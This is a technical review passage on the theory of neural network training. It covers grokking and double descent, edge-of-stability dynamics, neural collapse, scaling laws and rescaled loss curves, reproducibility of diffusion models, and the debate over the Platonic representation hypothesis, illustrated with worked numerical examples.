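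Such weak directions also raise the error peak in regression. Learning a weak direction amplifies any noise in the labels, which can raise the test error late in training. Without label noise, learning the same direction lowers the test error late in training. The two behaviours can therefore share a cause in linear regression, but not necessarily in a transformer.

Delayed generalisation does not require feature learning, since these linear models produce it without any. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' claim that a change from lazy to rich training can produce grokking. For modular addition, their account has stronger support than the linear alternatives, because Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned sines and cosines that its random starting weights did not supply. On an unfamiliar task, a delay could have either cause. The size of the weights won't identify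 the cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight norm and grokking often go together but that the causal relationship remains unclear. An exponential loss curve won't identify it either. Many researchers take such a curve as a sign of lazy training, but Zhang and colleagues produced one in a linear network that was learning features, by starting it near the right manifold.

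### Proposals for one account

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and the double descent that appears over training time are the same process. They describe a network as a collection of patterns that it learns at different speeds. A quick heuristic generalises well, a somewhat slower overfitting pattern generalises badly, and a slow pattern generalises well and eventually dominates. The share of training examples that pattern i handles correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

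pᵢ(t) = γᵢ/(1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

Here γᵢ is the largest share of examples the pattern can handle, αᵢ is its learning speed, and bᵢ is the time at which its share grows fastest. The network classifies a training example correctly if at least one pattern does. If two patterns handle 50% and 80% of the examples, training accuracy is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%. Each pattern also has a number for how well it generalises, which determines test accuracy. Davies and colleagues turned a double descent curve into a grokking curve by changing only γ for the heuristic and the slow pattern.

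The model has four adjustable numbers for each of three patterns and a further rule that favours the slow pattern, so it is not surprising that it can reproduce both curves. Nobody has derived these numbers from a network's weights or from gradient descent. Davies and colleagues also concede that, in their model, whether the network classifies an input correctly depends on whether the input belongs to the training set, when it should depend only on the input and the weights.

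The proposal did yield the new prediction that, if model size acts like training time, grokking should also appear as models grow. Davies and colleagues trained transformers of many widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As the width increased, the test loss fell, rose steeply around the size at which the models fitted their training data, and then fell again. Song and Ye's later experiments fit the proposed equivalence less well, because some of their mid-sized models generalised without memorising first.

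Davies and colleagues also found a quickly learned heuristic of the expected kind in the ordinary division run. The network soon learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which produces a small early rise in test accuracy. Accuracy on the remaining entries then drops below chance. They suggest that this follows from the structure of the division table, because answers that are common among the training entries for a given number must be rarer among the held-back ones.

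The best evidence for the role of different learning speeds comes from interventions on double descent. Davies and colleagues cite two examples. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the second descent over training time by adjusting the step sizes of different layers, and Stephenson and Lee avoided it by removing or speeding up the slow features. Weight decay is harder to fit into a single account. In work on double descent, weight decay can limit a network's capacity and prevent the network from learning slow features, but in grokking it makes generalisation happen earlier. Davies and colleagues speculate that weight decay hinders memorising solutions in grokking, but their model has no term for it.

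Nam and colleagues base their unified account on the equations of training rather than on a description of the curves. They argue that feedback between layers accounts for plateaus, sudden gains in ability, lazy and rich training, and grokking. They attribute grokking to initial weights that are too large for the network's target. They do not try to bring double descent into this account. They urge theorists to learn all they can from linear networks with several layers before turning to nonlinear ones.

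Their evidence is strongest for learning in stages. In earlier work by Nam's group, a network with nonlinear units learned many parity problems, some far more common in the data than others. A two-layer linear model, fitted only to the first problem, predicted when the network would learn the rest. However, the researchers had given the linear model every parity function as a ready-made feature. It therefore explains the order and timing of learning once the features exist, but not how a network finds the relevant positions, which Barak and colleagues studied.

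The solved equations explain grokking less fully. Nam and colleagues average the loss over the whole distribution of inputs, as if the training data were unlimited, so training and test loss are the same quantity and test loss cannot lag behind. The equations describe lazy and rich training, but the evidence linking these to delayed generalisation comes from experiments by Kumar's group and others. We had to train on a single data point to get a delay in the small example above.

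### Assumptions that fail in realistic networks

Some of the simplifications are easy to fix. Real inputs are not independent Gaussian draws of equal variance, but Simon and colleagues report that theorists can account for the structure of the data and still accurately predict the test error of linearised networks. Fixed features are a more serious limitation. Models that cannot learn features often overestimate how many examples a network needs, and their loss surface has only one basin, unlike that of a real network. The lazy approximation may still suit some practical work. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is nearly linear.

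The plateau calculations assume steps so small that training follows a smooth path. Their equations therefore have no learning rate η and cannot reproduce the rise in sharpness to 2/η that Cohen and co-workers observed. They also use squared error, which leaves out the growth of scores under the softmax loss, to which Prieto and colleagues attribute some of the delay in grokking. Zhang and colleagues' results on saddles and invariant manifolds hold for many losses, but their analysis of how training moves between saddles uses squared error.

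The largest remaining gap is in explaining deep networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and manifolds exist in deep networks and show simulations of deep networks moving between them, but they analyse this movement only in two-layer networks. A transformer combines attention, fully connected layers and connections that skip layers. Zhang and colleagues leave open which of these would gain units at each stage of training, and whether the network might instead grow more complex by bringing whole layers into use.

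## Measurements that give the same formula in different networks

Researchers discovered the rise in sharpness to 2/η by measuring real networks, not by solving a model. In this approach, which Simon and colleagues call top-down, an experimenter finds a quantity that obeys a simple equation in many networks, and theorists then try to explain the equation. They warn that most aggregate statistics of a network obey no simple, general law, or seem not to until somebody plots them against the right quantity. The known laws therefore come from the searches that succeeded, and three of the best known describe the curvature of the loss, the geometry of a classifier's last layer, and the size of the loss itself.

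### Sharpness and the learning rate

Along one direction near a minimum, the loss is roughly ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

If S = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten steps. If η is 0.11 instead, the factor is −1.2, and x grows to about six times its size in ten steps. The boundary between shrinking and growing is a factor of −1, which occurs when S = 2/η. In a bowl with many directions, each direction evolves separately, so training diverges if the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η.

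Standard optimisation theory therefore assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that it usually doesn't. While the sharpness is below 2/η, it tends to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from about 6 to about 2,228. Keeping it below 2/η throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with η = 0.16 took 329 steps.

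Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights start to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as the bowl calculation predicts, and the loss spikes. But training does not diverge. It enters a regime called the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers around 2/η and the loss jumps up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over long ones.

Two interventions show that the learning rate limits the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only at the new edge. They also tested momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. For the most common form of momentum, the bowl calculation puts the edge at (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η when β = 0.9. At each value of β they tested, the sharpness rose to the predicted edge and levelled off.

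They saw the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks trained on 5,000 photographs. They trained each network separately with squared error and with cross-entropy, the −log p loss from the clock example. They also saw it in a transformer trained on text, a deep linear network, and three standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

The main limitation is that practitioners almost never use full-batch gradient descent. With stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness does not settle at a value that theorists can calculate from the settings, although larger steps and smaller batches do keep it lower. In wide or shallow networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise too little to reach 2/η at a reasonable learning rate. With cross-entropy, it often drops near the end of training. For two classes, each example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p(1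 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. This factor falls from 0.25 when the network is undecided to about 0.01 when p is 99%.

### Why training does not diverge

The bowl calculation gives the boundary but wrongly predicts what happens beyond it. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the error to the next term in the approximation, which describes how the curvature itself changes from place to place. A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect:

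L(x, y) = ½yx² − y

The curvature in the x direction is y, so y is very nearly the sharpness as long as x is small. The term −y lowers the loss as y grows and stands in for progressive sharpening. Gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x and y ← y + η(1 − x²/2)

With η = 0.01 and x close to zero, y climbs by 0.01 per step. When y passes 200, x starts to grow, and once the size of x exceeds √2, y falls. When y drops below 200, x shrinks again and the cycle repeats. If x is 0.01 when y passes 200, y climbs to about 203, the size of x peaks at about 5, and y then falls to about 197. Swinging between the walls of a valley adds more loss where the valley is narrow, so on average the gradient pushes the weights towards a wider part.

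Damian and colleagues' general equations replace the 1s with two constants, one for the strength of progressive sharpening and one for how quickly the curvature changes. A change of variables turns a smoothed version of the equations into the predator–prey model of ecology. The theory implies that gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if it minimised the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. In a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, the predicted loss and sharpness closely followed the measured ones. However, the analysis allows for only one unstable direction, and the measured behaviour looked much more chaotic when several directions were unstable at once.

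*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives a differential equation, the central flow, for the smoothed path of the weights, instead of tracking each swing. In the example above, smoothing means replacing x² with 2, the only value at which y neither rises nor falls, so y stays at 200. In a real network, the flow goes down the loss with a penalty on curvature. It also splits the jagged loss curve into a part that falls steadily and a part that comes from the swings. The derivation is informal, but the flow accurately predicted smoothed loss curves for several practical architectures, both for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Finding an equivalent for stochastic training is still an open problem.

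None of this explains why the sharpness rises in the first place. Simon and colleagues report proofs for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. Self-stabilisation is a general property of gradient descent, whereas progressive sharpening occurs only for some losses, including those of neural networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that training on other well-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, can also converge despite high sharpness, but the final sharpness is often further from 2/η. The common feature of the networks is therefore that their sharpness tends to reach 2/η.

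### Class means at equal angles

A classifier's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, from which the output weights compute one score per class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied how these features and weights change when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly. In the pattern they found, called neural collapse, the features of all examples in a class move together until they are nearly equal to the class mean. The class means spread out until they have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and each class's output weights line up with its mean.

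The number of classes alone determines the angle. Measure the C class means from their common centre, so that they add up to zero, and scale them to length 1. If every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. Since this must be zero,

c = −1/(C − 1)

With two classes, the class means point in opposite directions. With three they lie 120° apart, and with four they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The angle is about 96° with ten classes and just over 90° with 1,000. The means are as widely spread as they can be, because the squared length of the sum of C unit vectors can't be negative, and so no arrangement of C directions has a lower average cosine between pairs.

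*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), a paper on removing hidden backdoors from networks, says that researchers have observed neural collapse in many datasets and architectures. It also notes that collapse is a matter of degree. The signs appear before the network reaches perfect training accuracy and strengthen afterwards, so the cosines only approach −1/(C − 1).

Simon and colleagues credit the explanation to Zhu and co-workers, who showed in 2021 that this arrangement minimises the loss when training combines cross-entropy with a little weight decay. We can see why by ignoring the earlier layers and treating the features as free variables, with a penalty on their size and the same number of examples in each class. For given output weights, the best features for an example are those that best balance a high score for its class against the penalty. This problem is the same for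 every example in a class and has exactly one solution, so all the examples in that class end up at the same point.

For the angles, suppose that each class mean has length 1 and that the class's output weights equal it. An example at its class mean then scores 1 for the right class and, for each wrong class, the cosine of the angle between the two class means. With three classes, the right class leads by 1 if the means are at right angles and by 1.5 if they are 120° apart. The weights are the same size in both cases, so the penalty on them is the same, but the larger lead gives a lower cross-entropy.

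This argument doesn't depend on what the images show. Ten kinds of animal produce the same geometry as ten digits, and ten arbitrary labels should too if the network can fit them. Collapse on the training data therefore can't show whether a network will generalise. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or on a new task. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, by contrast, cites Papyan and colleagues' experiments as evidence that training into this late phase improves generalisation and robustness. The two findings are compatible because longer training changes many things besides the geometry of the last layer.

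The formula also requires a layer with at least C − 1 features, because C directions at equal angles take up C − 1 dimensions. A layer with 2,048 features has enough for 1,000 classes. But a language model treats every token, a word or part of a word, as a class. With 50,000 tokens, the arrangement would need 49,999 dimensions, so a model with 4,000 features has too few.

In a plane, for example, three directions can all be 120° apart, but four cannot all be at equal angles. The most even arrangement of four is a cross, in which each direction has two neighbours at 90° and one opposite at 180°, so there are two cosines instead of one. Symmetry no longer determines which classes are opposite each other, so that may depend on the data. Language models break other assumptions too. The same words can continue in different ways, which normally keeps training error above zero, and some tokens are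 far more common than others. The exact angle therefore cannot carry over to these models, even if their features show some of the same clustering.

A different regularity may carry over better from image classifiers to language models. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that image classifiers separate classes better from layer to layer, often at a regular rate. He and Su found that each layer of a large language model reduces a measure of next-token prediction error by about the same factor.

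### Scaling laws and the shape of the loss curve

The simplest scaling law, L ≈ A·N^(−b), falls to zero as the network grows. Real text and images contain some unpredictability that no network can remove, so researchers usually add a constant:

L = L₀ + aK^(−b)

Here K is the amount of computation, L₀ is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. In Kaplan and co-workers' measurements of language models, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, the loss follows power laws with no double descent peak.

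*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) fits this equation to transformers that predict small images piece by piece, transformers that predict chess moves, and fully connected networks that learn an artificial function. Each task required different values of L₀, a and b. The artificial function is weaker evidence for a shared formula than the other two tasks, because Qiu and colleagues gave it a power-law spectrum to produce a scaling law.

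Their main result concerns the whole course of training. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, each on roughly the compute-optimal amount of data. Network size and data are compute-optimal when together they give the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. They subtracted L₀ from each loss curve, divided the result by its final value, and measured training time as a fraction of the total. After this rescaling, the curves for all network sizes lay almost exactly on top of each other.

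With a constant learning rate, a short calculation explains the match. Suppose that after t training tokens, a network with p parameters has the loss

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

in suitable units. Computation is proportional to t times p, so a network that is 1% larger can train on about 1% less data. At the best combination, a small change of this kind neither helps nor hurts, which requires μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). The two terms therefore have the same ratio in every network that gets its best amount of data. A fraction x of the way through training, the rescaled loss is

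ℓ(x) = (rx^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), where r = ν/μ

The formula no longer contains the number of parameters. For example, if μ and ν are both 0.5, the best combination is t = p. With t and p both at a million, the reducible loss is 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003 a quarter of the way through training and 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002 at the end. With both at 100 million, it is 0.0003 and 0.0002 at the same points. In both networks, the reducible loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

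Most practitioners lower the learning rate during training, which stops the loss from following a sum of power laws. For each schedule, the rescaled curves of different network sizes still matched, but different schedules gave different curves. Qiu and colleagues explain the match with a simple model of the noise from random batches, in which lowering the learning rate changes the curves of all network sizes in nearly the same way. For the image task, one fitted constant was enough to predict loss curves across several schedules, network sizes and training lengths.

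In runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves matched even more closely. For up to the last half of training, they differed between networks by less than a single network's loss differs between random seeds. Dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of the noise that the run has already accumulated, and a small learning rate adds little new noise before the end.

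The match is also a sensitive test of whether an engineer has scaled up a network properly. In the chess experiments, the best amount of data grew as p^1.02. When Qiu and colleagues increased the data as p^1.2 instead, the final losses got only slightly worse, but the rescaled curves clearly separated. In the fully connected networks, using the same learning rate at every width also separated the curves, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical.

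The common curve holds across network sizes within a single task and schedule, which is narrower than the "universal dynamics" of the paper's title. The largest transformers had only about eight times as many parameters as the smallest, and Qiu and colleagues describe their small-scale experiments as a proof of concept. Their calculation assumes power laws, so it explains why the curves match but not where the power laws come from.

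### Predicting the exponent from data

Theorists have several ideas about how structure in the data could set the exponent. One is that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw inputs. If the surface has d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about 2^d times as many examples, so a larger d should mean slower improvement. The exponent could also come from power laws within the task, or from the way networks pack many features into a limited number of dimensions.

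Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim the first theory that quantitatively predicts the exponents for modern language models trained on natural text. The theory covers the case where the amount of data limits performance, and it uses two measurements of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer.

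A rough argument shows how two such measurements could determine an exponent. Suppose the correlation between tokens n apart falls as 1/n. With D training tokens, sampling error is about 1/√D, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about √D. If the removable uncertainty falls as n^(−0.5) when the model uses n tokens of context, the reducible loss falls as (√D)^(−0.5), or D^(−0.25). With these illustrative values, reducing that loss tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. A text whose correlations weaken faster would have a smaller exponent, because extra data would increase the detectable distance by less.

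Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no adjustable parameters. They report that it closely matched the measured scaling of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers trained from scratch on two very different collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. This match is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit would be, because they got the formula's values by measuring the text rather than by fitting the loss curves. But they tested only two datasets and one broad type of architecture, and the theory does not cover scaling with network size or computation.

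Simon and colleagues, writing two months later, count this work as a step towards a general theory of exponents, which is still missing. They cite two 2026 papers for the possibility that architecture and optimiser also affect the exponent. If they do, the statistics of the text cannot determine the exponent on their own in general, though they may do so for well-tuned networks of similar design.

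### Where the constants come from

| Regularity | What networks share | What sets the constants | Main gap in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of stability | the same number: sharpness × η ≈ 2 | the optimiser | why sharpness rises |
| Neural collapse | the same number: cosine near −1/(C − 1) | the number of classes | how real layers reach this arrangement |
| Scaling laws | the same formula | the data, perhaps also architecture and optimiser | why the loss follows a power law, and with which exponent |
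| Rescaled loss curves | the same curve, across sizes within one task | the scaling exponents and the learning-rate schedule | the power laws that the calculation assumes |

The two regularities with exact numbers are also the better explained ones, probably for the same reason. One number depends on the learning rate and the other on the number of classes, both of which the experimenter chooses, and neither depends on the details of the data. That makes the numbers easy to derive, but it also makes them poor evidence of what a network has learned. A scaling exponent does depend on the structure of the data, which nobody designed and few have managed to describe mathematically.

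The explanations also differ in how well they account for exceptions. The calculation behind 2/η predicts how momentum moves the boundary, and the formula for cross-entropy explains why sharpness drops late in training. The geometry of neural collapse explains why the angles cannot all be equal when there are too many classes for the available dimensions. But a laboratory that changes its data or architecture usually still has to train a series of models to find out whether the scaling exponent has changed.

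## Comparing what differently built networks learn

For image classification, researchers have trained such series with two very different architectures. A convolutional network's filters build in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine distant patches from its first layer, so it has to learn most of these regularities from examples. If the two kinds of network still end up alike, their built-in assumptions can't fully explain the similarity.

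### Equal accuracy at equal cost

Early evidence favoured transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and compared it with ResNets after training both on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. Averaged over five datasets, the transformers reached the same performance with a quarter to half of the computation. Many researchers concluded that networks with fewer built-in assumptions gain more from large datasets. But the ResNet was already an old design, and when *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the convolutional network, it matched or outperformed similarly sized Swin Transformers, a leading transformer design for images.

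In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the comparison using much more computation. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The loss on held-out images followed a scaling law, as it does in language models. The table compares their largest network with published transformers, measuring computation in hours on one core of Google's TPU-v4 chip.

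| Network | Type | Core hours of pretraining | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The best reported NFNet without extra training data, a smaller one, reached 86.8%. Large-scale pretraining therefore seems to matter far more than the choice between the two architectures, and Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data count most for any sensibly designed model.

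However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The transformer accuracies come from earlier papers, which used a related dataset, JFT-3B. Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training hours by timing the original code on TPU-v4 chips. The NFNets were optimised for these chips, but the transformers may not have been. Simon and colleagues nevertheless base their claim of equal performance on this paper and *A ConvNet for the 2020s*.

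Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images will disagree on 20% of them if they never fail on the same image. A stronger test compares what the networks do with each input.

### The same picture from the same noise

Diffusion models allow such a test. They make a picture by removing noise a little at a time, and if the procedure adds no new randomness, the starting noise completely determines the picture a given network produces. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, obtained the near-identical pictures mentioned earlier from models trained on CIFAR-10. Some used a convolutional design called a U-Net, one used a transformer, and their training procedures also differed.

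The researchers used a network that detects copied images to measure the similarity between pairs of pictures from 10,000 starting noises. Their reproducibility score is the share of pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.6, where 0.4 already indicates a very strong visual resemblance. They also measured how many generated pictures were new, meaning not close copies of any training image.

The models agreed when the training set was small for the size of the network, because they reproduced training images. They also agreed when it was large, but on new images. Agreement was lower for training sets of intermediate size.

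The first kind of agreement follows from the training loss. The network learns to estimate the clean picture behind a noisy one. With squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Suppose the training set has two one-pixel pictures, −1 and +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate for a noisy value x is then tanh(x), or about 0.46 when x = 0.5. Any network with a low enough loss must give nearly that estimate, whatever its architecture. As the noise level falls, repeated denoising steps take every positive starting value to +1 and every negative one to −1.

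Zhang and colleagues found no comparable agreement in generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders, two older kinds of image generator, and inferred that these had not captured the distribution of the data. A simpler explanation may be that their training objective does not specify which noise should produce which picture. If a generator flips the sign of its noise before using it, it still produces the same collection of pictures, so two perfect generators could turn the same noise into different pictures. In a diffusion model, the way noise is added during training determines which picture each noise should produce.

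This argument does not explain why the networks agree on new pictures. A network that minimised its training loss exactly would only copy training images, so networks that generate nearly the same new images must all miss that minimum in nearly the same way. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because they all learn the true distribution that the training set came from.

Using separate training sets is a stricter test, because the models then have no images in common to copy. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models trained by Kadkhodaie and co-workers on non-overlapping parts of a dataset could also produce very similar pictures.

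The same paper points to a partial explanation. Over much of the denoising process, a trained network behaves almost like the best linear denoiser, which depends only on the average picture and on how pixels vary together. Along a direction in which the pictures have variance λ and the noise has variance σ², this denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the deviation from the average. With λ = 9 and σ² = 1, it keeps 90%. If the data were Gaussian, each half of a 50,000-picture dataset would typically give an estimate of λ within about 1% of the true value, and an error of that size changes the 90% by only about 0.1 percentage points. The linear parts of two networks trained on separate halves should therefore agree closely. But averages and correlations between pairs of pixels aren't enough to produce sharp objects, so the finer detail needs another explanation.

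Kamb and Ganguli derive some of that detail from two restrictions on the denoiser. Locality means each output pixel depends only on a small window of the noisy picture, and translation symmetry means the same rule applies at every position. A denoiser with these restrictions cannot identify which training picture it is restoring. It can only match each window to similar patches from any position in any training picture, so it can assemble new pictures from those patches.

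Simon and colleagues report that assumptions of this type accurately predict how diffusion models behave, and call them a partial explanation of why architectures agree. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* adds that Kamb and Ganguli's purely convolutional models sometimes fail to generate coherent pictures where models with attention succeed. The restrictions also do not explain the transformer, because nothing in its design makes it work locally. If it produces the same picture, it has presumably learned to do so from the data.

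### Counting shared neighbours

Networks that give the same outputs may still represent their inputs differently. Comparing representations directly is hard because one network may describe each input with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the third number in one has no counterpart in the other. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each network places close together.

Take five photographs with captions. A vision model represents each photograph, and a language model represents its caption. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each model uses a single number per input:

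| | cat | dog | horse | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Language model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

The first step is to find each item's nearest neighbour in each model. The dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in the vision model, but the horse in the language model. The other four items have the same nearest neighbour in both. The score is the share of items whose nearest neighbour is the same in both models, 4/5 = 0.8.

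More generally, for n inputs and k neighbours each, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

score = the average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours)/k

With k = 2, each item has the same two neighbours in both models, so the score rises to 1. A larger k makes the test coarser and raises the score expected by chance. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2.

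Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), depends on distances as well. It compares the two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs, after subtracting averages. When each representation is a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, about 0.99 in this example. It is this high because the gap between animals and vehicles dominates both rows, so the disagreement about the dog hardly affects it.

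### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on the same representation. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better networks recover more of the world behind them.

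The first comparison covered 78 vision models and measured their agreement on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. Models that solved more of 19 classification tasks agreed more with one another. However, 60 of the models were ResNets trained on many collections of images, some of them synthetic, so skill and training data varied together.

Their second experiment compared vision transformers with three families of language models, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they scored the agreement between every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher its agreement with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. As expected, agreement was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained with captions.

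The highest score was only 0.16, so the two models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of the ten for unrelated models. This is far above chance but far from full agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining. When they used CKA instead, they saw only a very weak trend.

Model stitching compares two networks by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other and training only a simple connecting layer between them. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible. In a 2015 study that Huh and colleagues describe, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. But the connecting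 layer can stretch and rotate the representation, so good performance doesn't show that the two networks place inputs at the same distances from one another.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models can seem more alike when they are not. The first comes from width. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and this baseline grows with the number of directions in which they vary. If two unrelated models each vary equally in 100 directions, their average CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 100/1,023, or 0.10. With 400 directions each, it is about 0.39. In contrast, the overlap expected by chance between an input's ten nearest neighbours in each model is about 0.01, however wide the models are.

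The second comes from depth. Researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, repeat the whole calculation, including the search over layers, and do this many times. Gröger and colleagues take the score that only 5% of the results exceed as a threshold τ and compute

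corrected score = (observed score − τ)/(1 − τ)

with zero for anything below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the design of Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Agreement about the distances to nearby inputs did not remain after the correction. They therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, in which networks converge only on which inputs are near which. They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances would necessarily have the same neighbours.

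Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can itself remove a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, even if the best observed score comes from other layers. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a best score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.25 to 0.15. If the larger model's best layers had a chance threshold of only 0.20, correcting them alone would give 0.31, and the score would still rise.

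In the LLaMA family, correcting the maximum changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its original direction. The evidence for convergence in CKA is therefore weaker than the uncorrected scores suggested, but the correction does not rule out convergence.

### Neighbours, distances and scale

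Mutual nearest neighbours compares only nearby inputs and ignores their exact distances, while CKA compares all inputs and uses those distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every input with the least total length, as a measure that covers all inputs but ignores exact distances. In the example above, both models give the same tree: cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car and car–lorry.

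After the correction for chance, more capable models agreed more about both these links and neighbours. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the models. The stricter they made this requirement, the flatter the trend became. But at the middle setting, a 1% mismatch in length cuts a link's weight to 37%, and at the strictest setting it cuts the weight to practically zero. Hardly anyone would expect separately trained networks to match that closely, so the trend's gradual weakening at looser settings is more informative.

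Shi and colleagues also question whether the tree measures anything global. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, which accounts for three of the four links in the example. In the real models, about 88% of the links that the trees shared were of this kind, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one.

The largest challenge is that, for many pictures, the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs (the closest 1%) may include quite unrelated ones because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared one vision model, DINOv2, with one language model, OpenLLaMA, as they added more inputs to the set. With ten neighbours each, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. In the larger set, the vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose,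 while the language model might match it to the same make of car in any pose.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so adding candidates does not cause the same fall in every pair of networks. Image–text agreement also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set's size. Similarly, among a million inputs, better language models no longer agreed more with the vision model about the ten nearest neighbours, but they did agree more about the nearest 1%.

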